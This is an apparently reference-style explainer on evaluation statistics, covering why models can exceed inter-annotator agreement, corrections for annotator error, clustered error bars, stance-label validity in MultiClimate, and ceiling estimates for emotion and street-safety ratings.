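A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other if it always chooses the more likely label. If each annotator has a 70% chance of labeling an item "positive", two annotators will agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always answers "positive" will match either of them 70% of the time. The agreement between two people is reduced by random variation in both sets of labels, while the agreement between a person and a consistent model is reduced only by the person's variation.

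In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues varied four conditions:

- how consistently the annotators labelled
- how far apart their thresholds for "positive" were
- how much the labels depended on a second number that the model couldn't see
- whether the model always gave its most likely answer or sometimes chose the other one at random

The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Its lead grew when the annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It also beat their agreement in a fairly realistic case with a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and some information hidden from the model.

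In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven it also answered partly at random. In the eighth, the model answered consistently but lacked much of the information, while the annotators were also consistent and had identical thresholds. The supposed ceiling therefore tends to hold when the model is weak and the annotators are careful and think alike. The figure of 46 out of 54 is not an estimate for real benchmarks, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings to produce both outcomes.

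Human agreement looked like an upper limit for so long because earlier models usually lacked information, which kept their scores below it. The MultiClimate models fit this pattern. BERT had no access to the stills, and the combined model had only 3,372 training pairs from which to learn how the annotators interpreted them.

### Correcting a score for annotator error

A simple model of annotator error shows how far above 0.826 a score on MultiClimate could go. Suppose that every pair has one correct label, both annotators are correct with probability $r$, their errors are independent, and errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. With $K$ possible labels, the annotators agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

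$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

For $K = 3$ and $A = 0.826$, this gives $r \approx 0.906$, so each annotator is right about 91% of the time. A perfect system would match an annotator's label whenever that annotator was right, so it would score about 0.91. This is higher than the agreement rate because two annotators usually have to both be right to agree, while a perfect system needs only one annotator to be right.

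The same reasoning corrects a system's score. If the system is right with probability $m$, and its errors are also independent and evenly spread, its expected score is

$$S = m\,r + \frac{(1-m)(1-r)}{K-1}$$

Solving for $m$ with three labels gives

$$m = \frac{2S - 1 + r}{3r - 1}$$

The best model of 2024 scored $S = 0.747$. By this estimate, it was right on about 81% of the pairs, and errors in the gold labels lowered its score. Using the pooled agreement of 0.813 instead raises the estimate to 82%.

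*TripScore* (2025) applies the same correction to judgements of travel plans, converting a model's 60.3% agreement with people into an estimated accuracy of 68.9%. It also checks the formula by using the agreement between pairs of annotators to predict how often three annotators will all agree. The prediction was 59.2% of items, and the actual figure was 59.0%. MultiClimate has only two annotators, which is too few for this check.

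The correction applies to a score that counts matching labels. For correlations with human ratings, the ceiling is the square root of the ratings' reliability, as *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) explains.

### When both annotators make the same mistake

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for two people who developed the guidelines together. Suppose a shared wrong rule leads both to give the same wrong label to 10% of the pairs, while their errors on the other 90% are independent as before. An overall agreement of 0.826 then requires each annotator to be right on only about 81% of all pairs, because the shared mistakes count as agreement.

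The table shows what this does to the correction.

| Annotators' errors | Annotators' accuracy | Perfect system's score | True accuracy of a system that scores 0.747 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 91% | 0.91 | 81% |
| 10% shared, and the system repeats them | 81% | 0.81 | 71% |
| 10% shared, and the system avoids them | 81% | 0.81 | 93% |

With the same level of human agreement, a system that is right 71% of the time and one that is right 93% of the time can get the same score. The ranking of systems can also be wrong. A system that followed the shared rule but was otherwise perfect would score 0.91, ten points more than a system that made no mistakes.

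The 91% estimate is close to the best case. Every disagreement means at least one annotator is wrong, so with 17.4% disagreement, the two annotators' average accuracy can't exceed 91.3%. Agreement doesn't set a similar lower limit on accuracy, because two people can give the same wrong label on any number of items. Even the check in TripScore would miss a wrong rule that all three annotators followed, because the resulting labels would look correct.

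A better way to estimate the labels' accuracy is to have someone else check a sample carefully. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting whether a speaker on the phone has finished their turn, had one listener check 197 clips and estimated that 97.1% of the test labels were right. A system that scored well above that would be reproducing labelling errors. The best model reached 86.13%, so label errors were not yet the main limit. Three of the listener's 197 checks also turned out to be wrong. A further problem with stance is that some pairs have two defensible readings, so there is no correct label to check against.

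### When a score is a lower bound

A system's agreement with imperfect human labels can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove that this holds if, on the items where the human label is wrong, the system gives the correct label at least as often as it gives any particular wrong one.

The proof divides the items into two groups. Where the human label is right, every match is a correct answer. Where it is wrong, a match means that the system repeated the human error, and by assumption it does this no more often than it gives the correct answer. If $h$ is the human label, $s$ the system's label and $t$ the true label, then

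$$P(s = h) \le P(s = t \mid h = t)\,P(h = t) + P(s = t \mid h \ne t)\,P(h \ne t) = P(s = t)$$

The condition sounds mild, and even random guessing meets it. Xu and colleagues tested it by asking ten crowdworkers to find the most common colour or shape in each of 100 generated images of coloured shapes. When the crowdworkers' majority was wrong about the shape, a weaker model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%. But these models had learned from other generated images and not from the crowdworkers' labels, so they could not have learned their mistakes.

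The MultiClimate models could have learned mistakes that the annotators shared, because the same two people labelled the training and test videos. In the second row of the table above, the system scores 0.747 but is right only 71% of the time because it has learned such a mistake. The 0.747 is therefore a lower bound on true accuracy only if the annotators shared no wrong rule that the models could learn.

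Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy. If each annotator is more likely to be right when another is right, this accuracy is at most roughly the square root of their average agreement. A system that scores above the limit is more accurate than the average annotator, if both conditions hold. Xu and colleagues found by this test that SemBERT, a 2020 model, was more accurate than the average annotator at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.919, above the limit of 0.879 for the five annotators per item.

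For MultiClimate, the square root of 0.826 is 0.909. A perfect system's expected score against a single annotator's labels is only about 0.906, so researchers could hardly use this test set to show that any system is better than its annotators. Xu and colleagues advise using more annotators than there are labels, which here means at least four. They also recommend collecting a few labels of known accuracy to test the conditions.

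*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that popular language benchmarks have serious limitations that affect their comparisons of people with models. The "HUMAN" row in MultiClimate is also limited because it compares two authors who knew the guidelines well. Someone who had just read the guidelines would probably score lower.

### Ten videos are fewer than 420 tests

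If the 420 test pairs were independent, the standard error of a score of 0.747 would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.747 \times 0.253}{420}} \approx 0.021$$

and the 95% margin would be about 4 points either way. But pairs from the same video have the same speaker, topic and style, and often the same sentence. If a model misunderstands a video's tone, it may get dozens of pairs wrong at once.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for test questions that come in such groups. It adds to the usual variance a term for every two questions in the same group that tend to be right or wrong together. If this tendency has the same correlation $\rho$ everywhere and each group has $g$ questions, the standard error grows by a factor of

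$$\sqrt{1 + (g-1)\,\rho}$$

The test videos have between 30 and 59 pairs each. Allowing for these unequal sizes, the margins are as follows.

| Correlation within a video | 95% margin | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points | 420 |
| 0.02 | 5.7 points | 225 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 points | 133 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 points | 79 |
| 0.2 | 12.9 points | 43 |

A correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the margin. Even these figures are a little too low, because ten videos are too few to estimate the variation between videos precisely. The usual adjustment raises the 9.6 points to about 11.

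The correlation for the best model is unknown, but for the two annotators, the differences in agreement between videos suggest a value of about 0.02. A model's accuracy can vary far more between videos. IDEFICS without training had an accuracy of 0.347 overall but only 0.167 and 0.163 on two videos with few "support" labels. Effects of this size also occur in established benchmarks. Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, but only 1.1 times as large for another reading test.

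Neither MultiClimate nor the 2025 follow-up reports a margin of error, and *evalci* (2026) notes that researchers have largely reported scores without one. This omission affects a central conclusion of the paper, that stills and sentences together work best. BERT's score rose by 4.2 points when the researchers added ViT. Both models answered the same questions, so Miller would compare their results question by question, which usually reduces the uncertainty. If those results were correlated at 0.5, the margin for the difference would be about 4.3 points, even ignoring any effect of grouping. The stills may well have helped, but ten videos are too few to show it.

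Labelling more sentences from the same ten videos would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.1 the margin could never fall below about 8.5 points. Testing on more videos would be much more effective. The researchers could divide all 100 videos into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been the test set. At the same correlation, this would reduce the margin to about 4 points without any new labels. However, the gold labels for the other 90 videos come from a single annotator, so their reliability is unknown.

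### Negative content labelled "oppose"

The meaning of the labels is also a problem, and more videos would not solve it. In research on climate change, stance usually refers to whether someone considers climate change a real concern, and Wang and colleagues describe it this way when they discuss earlier work. But their guidelines define "oppose" as negative sentiment or criticism towards climate change or related aspects, with examples that include "negative consequences" and "adverse effects". Under these guidelines, annotators should label a speaker who warns that drought is driving people from their homes as "oppose", even though the speaker is obviously concerned about climate change.

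Some of the labels are odd. Most pairs in a Red Cross video about the inequalities of climate change are labeled "oppose". Pangtey and colleagues also reproduce an "oppose" example in which a NASA climate adviser says that the problem is global, is felt locally and will last for decades or centuries. The *Simpsons* meme about the worst day "so far" is labeled "convinced" in ClimateMemes, but it would probably be labeled "oppose" here because it stresses bad consequences.

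The language models Llama 3 and Gemma 2 gave different labels to one such sentence, "Injuries, property damage – even homelessness and loss of loved ones." Llama 3 chose "oppose" because the speaker sees climate change as harmful, while Gemma 2 chose "support" because the speaker seems to want action against it. The gold label is "oppose", so Gemma 2 was marked wrong, although its answer fits the usual meaning of stance better.

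Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mixture of stance and sentiment. They use it to explain why IDEFICS, before training on the dataset, never answered "oppose" and labelled 85% of the "oppose" pairs "support". They call this a bias of the model, which is partly right, because IDEFICS also labelled 70% of the "neutral" pairs "support". But many of its answers on the "oppose" pairs may have been reasonable readings of the speaker's stance. After training, it gave the gold label for 83% of those pairs, so it had learned the annotators' definition, though not necessarily anything about stance.

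The correction for annotator error fails when annotators share a rule like this. The test set has 153 "oppose" pairs. If half of them express concern about climate change, a system that applied the usual definition of stance perfectly would lose about 18 points.

The kappa of 0.703 can't reveal this validity problem. Models can also agree on wrong labels. In *NepPlural*, models that had to choose a persona for every comment agreed with each other but scored badly against human labels, because they assigned personas to comments that had none.

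Annotators could answer two questions about each test pair: whether the content is positive or negative, and whether the speaker considers climate change a serious problem. If the existing labels matched the first answer more closely than the second, the benchmark would mainly measure sentiment. At two minutes per pair, one person could annotate the whole test set in about 14 hours.

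## Emotion labels and street photographs, and the highest score a system could reach

A system can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, so their agreement is not its ceiling. Researchers could calculate the real ceiling if they knew how a large population would label each item. In practice they have a handful of labels per item and must estimate the rest. Two studies from 2026, one of emotions in text and one of how safe streets look in photographs, made such estimates. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

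### Three scoring rules, three ceilings

Suppose 70% of people would call a comment angry and 30% would call it neutral. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes three ways to score a system on such a comment.

If the score compares the system with one randomly chosen annotator, the best strategy is always to give the commonest label, which is right 70% of the time. Where $p_i(y)$ is the share of people who would give item $i$ the label $y$, the least possible error on the item is

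$$e_i^* = 1 - \max_y p_i(y)$$

The ceiling for a benchmark is one minus the average of $e_i^*$ over its items.

The same answer scores higher when it is compared with a majority vote, because the vote usually goes to the more popular label. Three annotators would choose "angry" by majority 78% of the time, and a very large panel would almost always do so. The highest possible score therefore depends on the size of the panel as well as on people's opinions.

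If the score uses the full distribution of labels, the system has to report a probability for each label. A common measure is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 q(y)$ over people's labels, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the system gave to label $y$. Lower is better, and the minimum is the entropy of the true distribution:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

If 70% of annotators choose "angry" and 30% choose one other label, the lowest expected log loss is 0.88 bits, and only a system that reports 70% and 30% for those labels reaches it. A system that reports 99% for "angry" has an expected loss of 2.0 bits, although its top answer is the same.

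LeWiDi, a recurring competition on learning from disagreement, used cross-entropy in its earlier rounds. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) explains that the organisers have since adopted Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares of each label. Wasserstein distance, used for ordered scales, also counts how far along the scale the probability would have to move. Both are easy to read because a perfect match gives zero, but a small panel rarely shows the true shares. If the true shares were 70% and 30%, a system that reported them would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.41 against panels of three, while one that reported 67% and 33% would do slightly better, at 0.39. Under cross-entropy, the system that reported the true shares would have the better average score.

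The number of annotators needed also depends on the measure. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on samples from a dataset with 100 judgements per item. The models stopped getting much closer to the full distribution at about 10 annotators per item, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree on.

### Why small panels make the ceiling look too high

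For the angry comment, taking the shares in each three-person panel at face value overestimates the ceiling by an average of nine points. Of these panels, 37% would be unanimous, which implies a best accuracy of 100%, and the other 63% would split two to one, which implies 67%. The average is 79%, while the true ceiling is 70%.

| Annotators per item | Average estimate of the ceiling against one annotator (true value 70%) | True ceiling against the panel's majority |
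|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% |
| 11 | 71% | 92% |

Labelling more items does not remove the bias, because the estimates err in the same direction on average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, with two labels, the estimated minimum error is never too high on average. With $m$ annotators per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ if annotators clearly favour one label on every item, but it can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{m}$ where opinion is nearly even. If people are evenly split, the highest accuracy a system could reach is 50%, but panels of three give an average estimate of 75%.

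Overestimating the highest score a system can reach makes the system seem to have a lot of room to improve when it may have little.

### GoEmotions and its 3.4 annotators

GoEmotions consists of 57,828 Reddit comments that annotators labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral category. It contains no images, but its average of 3.4 annotators per comment is close to that of many multimodal benchmarks, and it includes each annotator's labels. Inoshita merged the labels into seven classes and compared three estimates of the lowest error a system could achieve when scored against a randomly chosen annotator.

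- The plug-in estimate takes the observed shares at face value and gives 0.258.
- The empirical Bayes estimate gives 0.379. It learns from the whole dataset how often annotators are unanimous and which emotions they confuse. If three annotators chose "anger", the plug-in estimate puts the minimum error at zero, while this one allows that a fourth might have chosen "disgust".
- The NSB estimate, named after the physicists Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, uses a Bayesian method designed for very few observations and gives 0.391.

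The highest possible accuracy is therefore between 61% and 74%. The main classifier that Inoshita tested, a small language model trained on GoEmotions, had an error of 0.388. A better system could remove a third of that error by the plug-in estimate, but by the NSB estimate the classifier's error was already slightly below the lowest possible.

To see which estimate to trust, Inoshita simulated data with a known minimum error of 0.261. With three labels per item, the plug-in estimate was on average 0.072 too low, the NSB estimate was 0.064 too high, and the empirical Bayes estimate was off by 0.001. This favours empirical Bayes, but the simulated opinions came from the family of distributions that the method assumes, and real opinions may not fit that family as well.

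Ceiling estimates can also be circular. In the angry comment example, a predictor that repeats the majority of three annotators would match 79% of those annotators' labels but only 61% of new annotators'. To avoid this, Inoshita randomly divided each comment's annotators into two groups, estimated the ceiling from one group, and scored the classifier against the other.

The split leaves an average of only 2.3 annotators for the estimate, which worsens the small-panel bias. Inoshita divides the minimum error by the classifier's error to get the irreducible share, the fraction of the classifier's error that no system could avoid. With the split, the plug-in estimate of this share is about 0.52. Dividing 0.258 by 0.388 would give 0.66.

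### Labels that people would not repeat

Some disagreement comes from annotators' slips. Inoshita's method for removing them draws on *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), in which Gordon, Zhou and colleagues wanted to score systems against each annotator's primary label. An annotator's primary label is the one they would give most often if they could label the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

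Let $f$ be the probability that a recorded label differs from the annotator's primary label. With two possible labels, a person who labels an item twice contradicts themselves if exactly one of the two answers is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction is then $r = 2f(1-f)$, so

$$f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, with about 100,000 repeated labels. They grouped the comments by how evenly annotators split on them, since people change their minds more often on contested comments. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels agreed, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an $f$ of about 0.18.

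The next step removes the slips from the observed share $p$. For two labels, the corrected share is

$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f}$$

with negative values set to zero. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and $f$ is 0.176, the corrected share is about 65%. The highest possible accuracy on that comment rises by the same five points.

To find the ceiling for a dataset, the researchers scored an "oracle" that always gives the majority label.

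| Task | Oracle's accuracy on recorded labels | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The oracle would score 100% on every task if the gold labels were majority votes. On credibility, however, more than a third of annotators' primary labels differ from the oracle's answers, even after correction. That figure is the least certain in the table because the dataset had only 50 articles and no repeated labels. The researchers had to estimate $f$ from how well other annotators' patterns predicted each label. On the toxicity data, this method gave an $f$ of 0.163, compared with 0.122 from repeated labels.

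For toxicity, Gordon and colleagues report precision, recall and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a system ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The oracle sets an upper limit only on accuracy, though they call its results the highest any classifier could achieve. A real model they tested had a recall of 0.499, above the oracle's 0.494, and a system that flagged every comment would have perfect recall. Ranking comments by the share of people who find them toxic would also produce a better ROC curve than the oracle's yes-or-no answers.

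The correction helps but is incomplete. For 577 comments, some annotators had each given at least three labels, so the researchers could use each person's most frequent label as the primary one. The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to its accuracy on those primary labels.

The method also removes only momentary slips. An annotator who has misunderstood the guidelines will repeat the mistake, and the method will treat it as an opinion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* reports evidence of both stable bias and momentary noise in a language dataset.

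### What survives of the GoEmotions ceiling

Inoshita's version does not need repeated labels. It assumes that each annotator gives random labels at their own rate, and estimates that rate by comparing their labels with other annotators' labels for the same comments. Combined with the plug-in estimate and the split, this lowers the minimum error to 0.150, which is 38.6% of the classifier's error.

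The irreducible share ranges from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and on whether the noise is removed. A share above 1 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible system, which is impossible if the estimated minimum is correct. Inoshita treats such values as a warning that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into the training data.

A claim counted as established only if it held under the most conservative estimate for both seven and four classes. The only claim that met this standard was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. The lowest value for this share across different noise settings and random splits was 0.3375.

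The true share is probably well above that. When Inoshita simulated labels with as few annotators per comment as GoEmotions has, the method estimated a noise rate of 0.375 where the true rate was 0.212, and a minimum error of 0.216 where the true value was 0.373. Removing too much noise and using too few annotators both lower the estimate of the minimum error.

The 33% is a lower estimate of how much error comes from lasting disagreement alone. When estimating the highest possible score on the recorded labels, the minimum error should also include random slips, because no system can predict them. The plug-in share of 0.52, from before the noise correction, is the better conservative estimate for that purpose.

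The irreducible share of the error also depends on the classifier. Four models trained on GoEmotions had errors between 0.382 and 0.419, and the largest was no better than two smaller ones. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only eight examples, had an error of 0.526. The irreducible share, estimated by empirical Bayes, was about 1.01 for the best model and 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini. None of these models is newer than 2024, so the results do not show whether a current system would come closer to the minimum error.

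Inoshita also treated each emotion as a yes-or-no question, which gives a minimum error of 0.003 for grief and 0.218 for neutral. The paper describes the emotions with low values as having high agreement, but rarity better explains the figure for grief. Annotators used this label about 0.3% of the time, so a system that never answered "grief" would already be close to the minimum error. The value could be this low even if annotators hardly ever agreed on which comments express grief.

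### Perceived safety in street photographs

When people rate items on a scale, researchers usually score a system by how strongly its answers correlate with the average rating. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* calculates the highest correlation a system could reach. Its own system plans walking routes that feel safe. A vision-language model describes each street photograph, and a classifier uses the description to label the perceived risk as low, neutral or high.

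To test the classifier, volunteers in 70 online sessions looked at photographs of places in Huddersfield, England, imagined standing there and rated from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel. They gave 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs, an average of 7.4 each. The correlation between the classifier's answers and the average ratings was only 0.262.

The volunteers disagreed a lot. Two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average. To work out the effect on the score, suppose each rating is the photograph's true average in the population plus random noise. The reliability of a single rating, $r_1$, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between photographs. Averaging $k$ ratings divides the variance of the noise by $k$, which leads to the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

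$$R_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

A system that reported the true average for every photograph would still not correlate perfectly with the observed averages, because they contain noise. Its expected correlation is $\sqrt{R_k}$. The study estimates $r_1$ at 0.138, so with 7.4 ratings per photograph, $R_k$ is 0.542 and the ceiling is about 0.74 (the paper reports 0.737). The classifier's correlation of 0.262 is 35.5% of the reported ceiling.

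The published figures don't fit together exactly, but the difference is too small to matter. The researchers repeatedly split each photograph's ratings into two random halves, whose averages correlated at 0.356. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for all the ratings together. The square root of 0.525 is 0.725, slightly below the published 0.737.

The uneven number of ratings is a bigger complication. Sixteen photographs had about 64 ratings each, while most had around five, so the average of 7.4 describes few of them. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling for such cases from the individual ratings:

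$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y})}}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the variance of the $m_i$ ratings for item $i$, $n$ is the number of items and $\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y})$ is the variance of the items' average ratings. The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin tested this by dividing the raters into two groups in a film dataset with 5 to 583 ratings per film. The groups' averages correlated at 0.73. The formula predicted 0.72, but a standard measure that assumes every film has the same number of ratings gave 0.90.

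### Is a third of the ceiling a bad score?

The ceiling is the score a perfect system would get, and no single person would reach it either. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) therefore calculates what one human rater would score, $\sqrt{r_1 R_k}$. When 80 people rated the fluency of language learners, the formula gave 0.60 and the measured value was 0.62. For the street photographs, the formula gives about 0.27. The classifier scored 0.262, which is far below the ceiling, but it predicts the average rating about as well as one more volunteer would.

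The tiny training set, which came from another country and a different type of camera, is more likely to be holding the system back than noise in the ratings. The researchers also tested a pipeline that had scored 44% higher on a benchmark of 49 photographs, but it reached a correlation of only 0.250 on the Huddersfield photographs. Because the two systems' answers correlated at only 0.155, the paper suggests that both had run into the same external constraint. Noisy ratings can't be that constraint. If the researchers had put both systems' answers on the same scale and averaged them, the correlation with the human ratings would have been about 0.34, so each system evidently missed something that the other picked up.

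With more raters, it becomes easier to tell a weak system from noisy labels. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models' emotional ratings of images with the average ratings of at least 39 people per image. The models' ratings of how pleasant an image is correlated with the human averages at more than 0.84. Their ratings of arousal, meaning how strongly an image stirs the viewer, correlated at only 0.44 to 0.52. Even if one arousal rating were as unreliable as one safety rating, the highest correlation a system could reach with 39 raters would be 0.93. The models were therefore poor at predicting arousal.

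### How many raters a system is worth

A manager choosing between a system and human raters may find a correlation or error rate hard to interpret. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure called rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined judgement does as well as the system.

They first argue that when labels are subjective, a system should be scored against one rater at a time and the results averaged. Scoring against a majority vote gives full credit for matching the winning label, however narrow the win, and this can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a benchmark has 50 clear items on which 90% of people agree and 50 contested items on which 60% agree. System A gives the popular answer everywhere except on 20 contested items, and system B gives it everywhere except on 10 clear ones. Against the majority of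 a very large panel, B wins by 90% to 80%. Against individual people, A wins by 71% to 67%, because four people in ten still agree with its unpopular answers.

The argument does not apply if an objective answer exists and all mistakes are equally harmful. To find out whether a scan shows a tumour, for example, researchers should use a biopsy rather than ask more radiologists. Resnick and colleagues also assume that each label is the rater's real opinion, so accidental errors can still distort the score.

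To calculate rater equivalence, researchers set aside one rater's labels for scoring. They form panels of different sizes from the remaining raters, combine each panel's labels into a prediction and score it against the labels they set aside. The system's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the panels' score reaches the system's. This number can be fractional. A value of 1.96, for example, corresponds to using two raters on 96% of the items and one on the rest.

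How the labels are combined matters a great deal, because a poor method makes the panels' predictions worse and the system look better by comparison. The researchers prefer to base each panel's prediction on the rest of the dataset. For example, if 90% of other items with two "yes" votes and one "no" received "yes" as the next vote, a panel with those votes predicts "yes" with a probability of 0.9.

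They reanalysed three earlier studies:

- A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 7.63 raters after they adjusted its probabilities to match the observed frequencies, and 4.24 before.
- A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 raters, although the original study had reported precision and recall of 50% to 75%.
- Reddit's vote counts, used to predict which of two images people would prefer, were worth 2.39 raters, even though most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. With a simpler way of combining the panel's labels, the same votes seemed to be worth 11.41 raters.

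Measured by correlation, the street classifier would be worth just under one rater. The method is limited for many of the benchmarks with few annotators. If each item has three labels, one is used for scoring, so the largest possible panel has two people. If a system does better than that panel, researchers learn only that it is worth more than two raters.

### Whose ceiling it is

Each of these ceilings depends on the group of annotators and the guidelines, labels and information they worked with, so it can change even if the items stay the same.

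The volunteers who rated the streets found the study through the project's website, so the ceiling of 0.737 applies to agreement with people like them. In sessions where the rater identified as a woman or girl, the classifier's correlation with the average rating was 0.261, compared with 0.138 in the other sessions. This difference could be due to chance. The two groups' ceilings may also differ, because the first group supplied almost twice as many ratings.

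Guidelines and label sets determine what annotators can disagree about. When Inoshita merged the seven emotion classes into four, the estimated minimum error fell from 0.258–0.391 to 0.227–0.328. A new rule for borderline cases could lower it further, even if annotators understood the comments no better.

Context can affect labels so much that a model appears to beat the best possible score. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, whose original labels came largely from the searches that found the full-size images. For a later version called CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each picture after it had been shrunk, which made many pictures harder to recognise. Ushio and colleagues show that the minimum error estimated from these labels is higher than the error a real model achieved on the original ones. The estimate is too high for the original labels because they reflect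 more information than the CIFAR-10H labellers could see.

A system can also exceed the ceiling for a random annotator if it knows whose label it has to predict. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes scores that compare predictions with each annotator's own labels. Similarly, when one person labels a whole benchmark, as with ClimateMemes, a system can learn that person's habits. The person's consistency in labelling then limits the system's score.

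## Simulations of how many ratings each item needs

A research team that can afford 1,000 labels could label 1,000 memes once, 200 memes five times or ten memes a hundred times. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this decision to judging a restaurant, where 1,000 people could each try one meal or 20 people could each try the same 50. Benchmarks usually have between one and five labels per item. Several simulation studies suggest that this is often too few, while a study of translation quality found that more items were a better use of the money than a second rating of each. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they scored systems in different ways. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

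### Simulating a better and a worse system

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how many ratings a benchmark needs to show that one system is better than another. Hardly any dataset has enough ratings to answer this directly, so they built a simulator and fitted it to seven real text datasets.

The simulator first draws an average rating and a spread for each item from distributions that resemble those in the real dataset. It then draws the item's individual ratings from a bell curve with that average and spread. The better system's responses come from the same distribution as the human ratings. For the worse system, the simulator shifts each item's average up or down by a random amount. Each system gives as many responses to an item as there are human ratings for it.

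The main score is the mean absolute error, which is the distance between the system's average response and the average human rating for each item, averaged over all items. The researchers compared the gap between the two systems' errors with the gaps that arise when the systems' responses are mixed at random. They counted the worse system as detected if random mixing produced a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

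The table shows the smallest sufficient budget and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. The shifts appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Shifts up to 0.1: total ratings | Per item | Shifts up to 0.2: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Amazon reviews | 4,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 4,000 | 10 | 200 | 1 |
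| Abuse of chatbots | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Offensive tweets | 20,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 20,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Homan and colleagues conclude that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common scores, and that collecting up to 100 ratings per item can be a better use of a fixed budget. The real Brexit dataset has 1,120 tweets with six labels each. Its total of 6,720 labels is far below either budget in the dataset's row.

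Measuring Hate Speech is the exception because its annotators disagree less about each item. In the fitted model, ratings of the same item have an average standard deviation of about 0.06, compared with 0.20 for the toxic comments, so collecting more ratings per item adds little. The best number of ratings therefore depends on how much annotators disagree, and 100 is not a general rule.

### Matching the majority or the whole distribution

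Stance and frames are categories, not points on a scale. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulations to categorical labels and compared several scores. Accuracy measures how often the system's most frequent answer to an item matches the annotators' most frequent label. Total variation, like Manhattan distance, compares the system's and the annotators' shares for every label.

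| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Per item | Total variation: total ratings | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code, offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

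One or two ratings per item were best for accuracy in four of the five datasets, while the best number for total variation was always at least 40. Korn and Welty, who co-wrote the paper, recommend using more items to match the majority vote and more annotators to capture the range of opinion. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if researchers divide them well.

When total variation is the metric, the best ways to divide a ratings budget would produce benchmarks with very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in a simulation because the worse system makes the same kind of random error on every item. Real systems have particular weaknesses, such as sarcasm or unfamiliar meme templates, and eight items can't reveal many of them.

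The best number of ratings per item also depends on how researchers define reliability. The table uses the p-value, the probability of seeing such a large gap if the systems were equally good. When Pandita and colleagues instead looked for the narrowest confidence interval at the same budgets, the best number for total variation fell to between one and eight.

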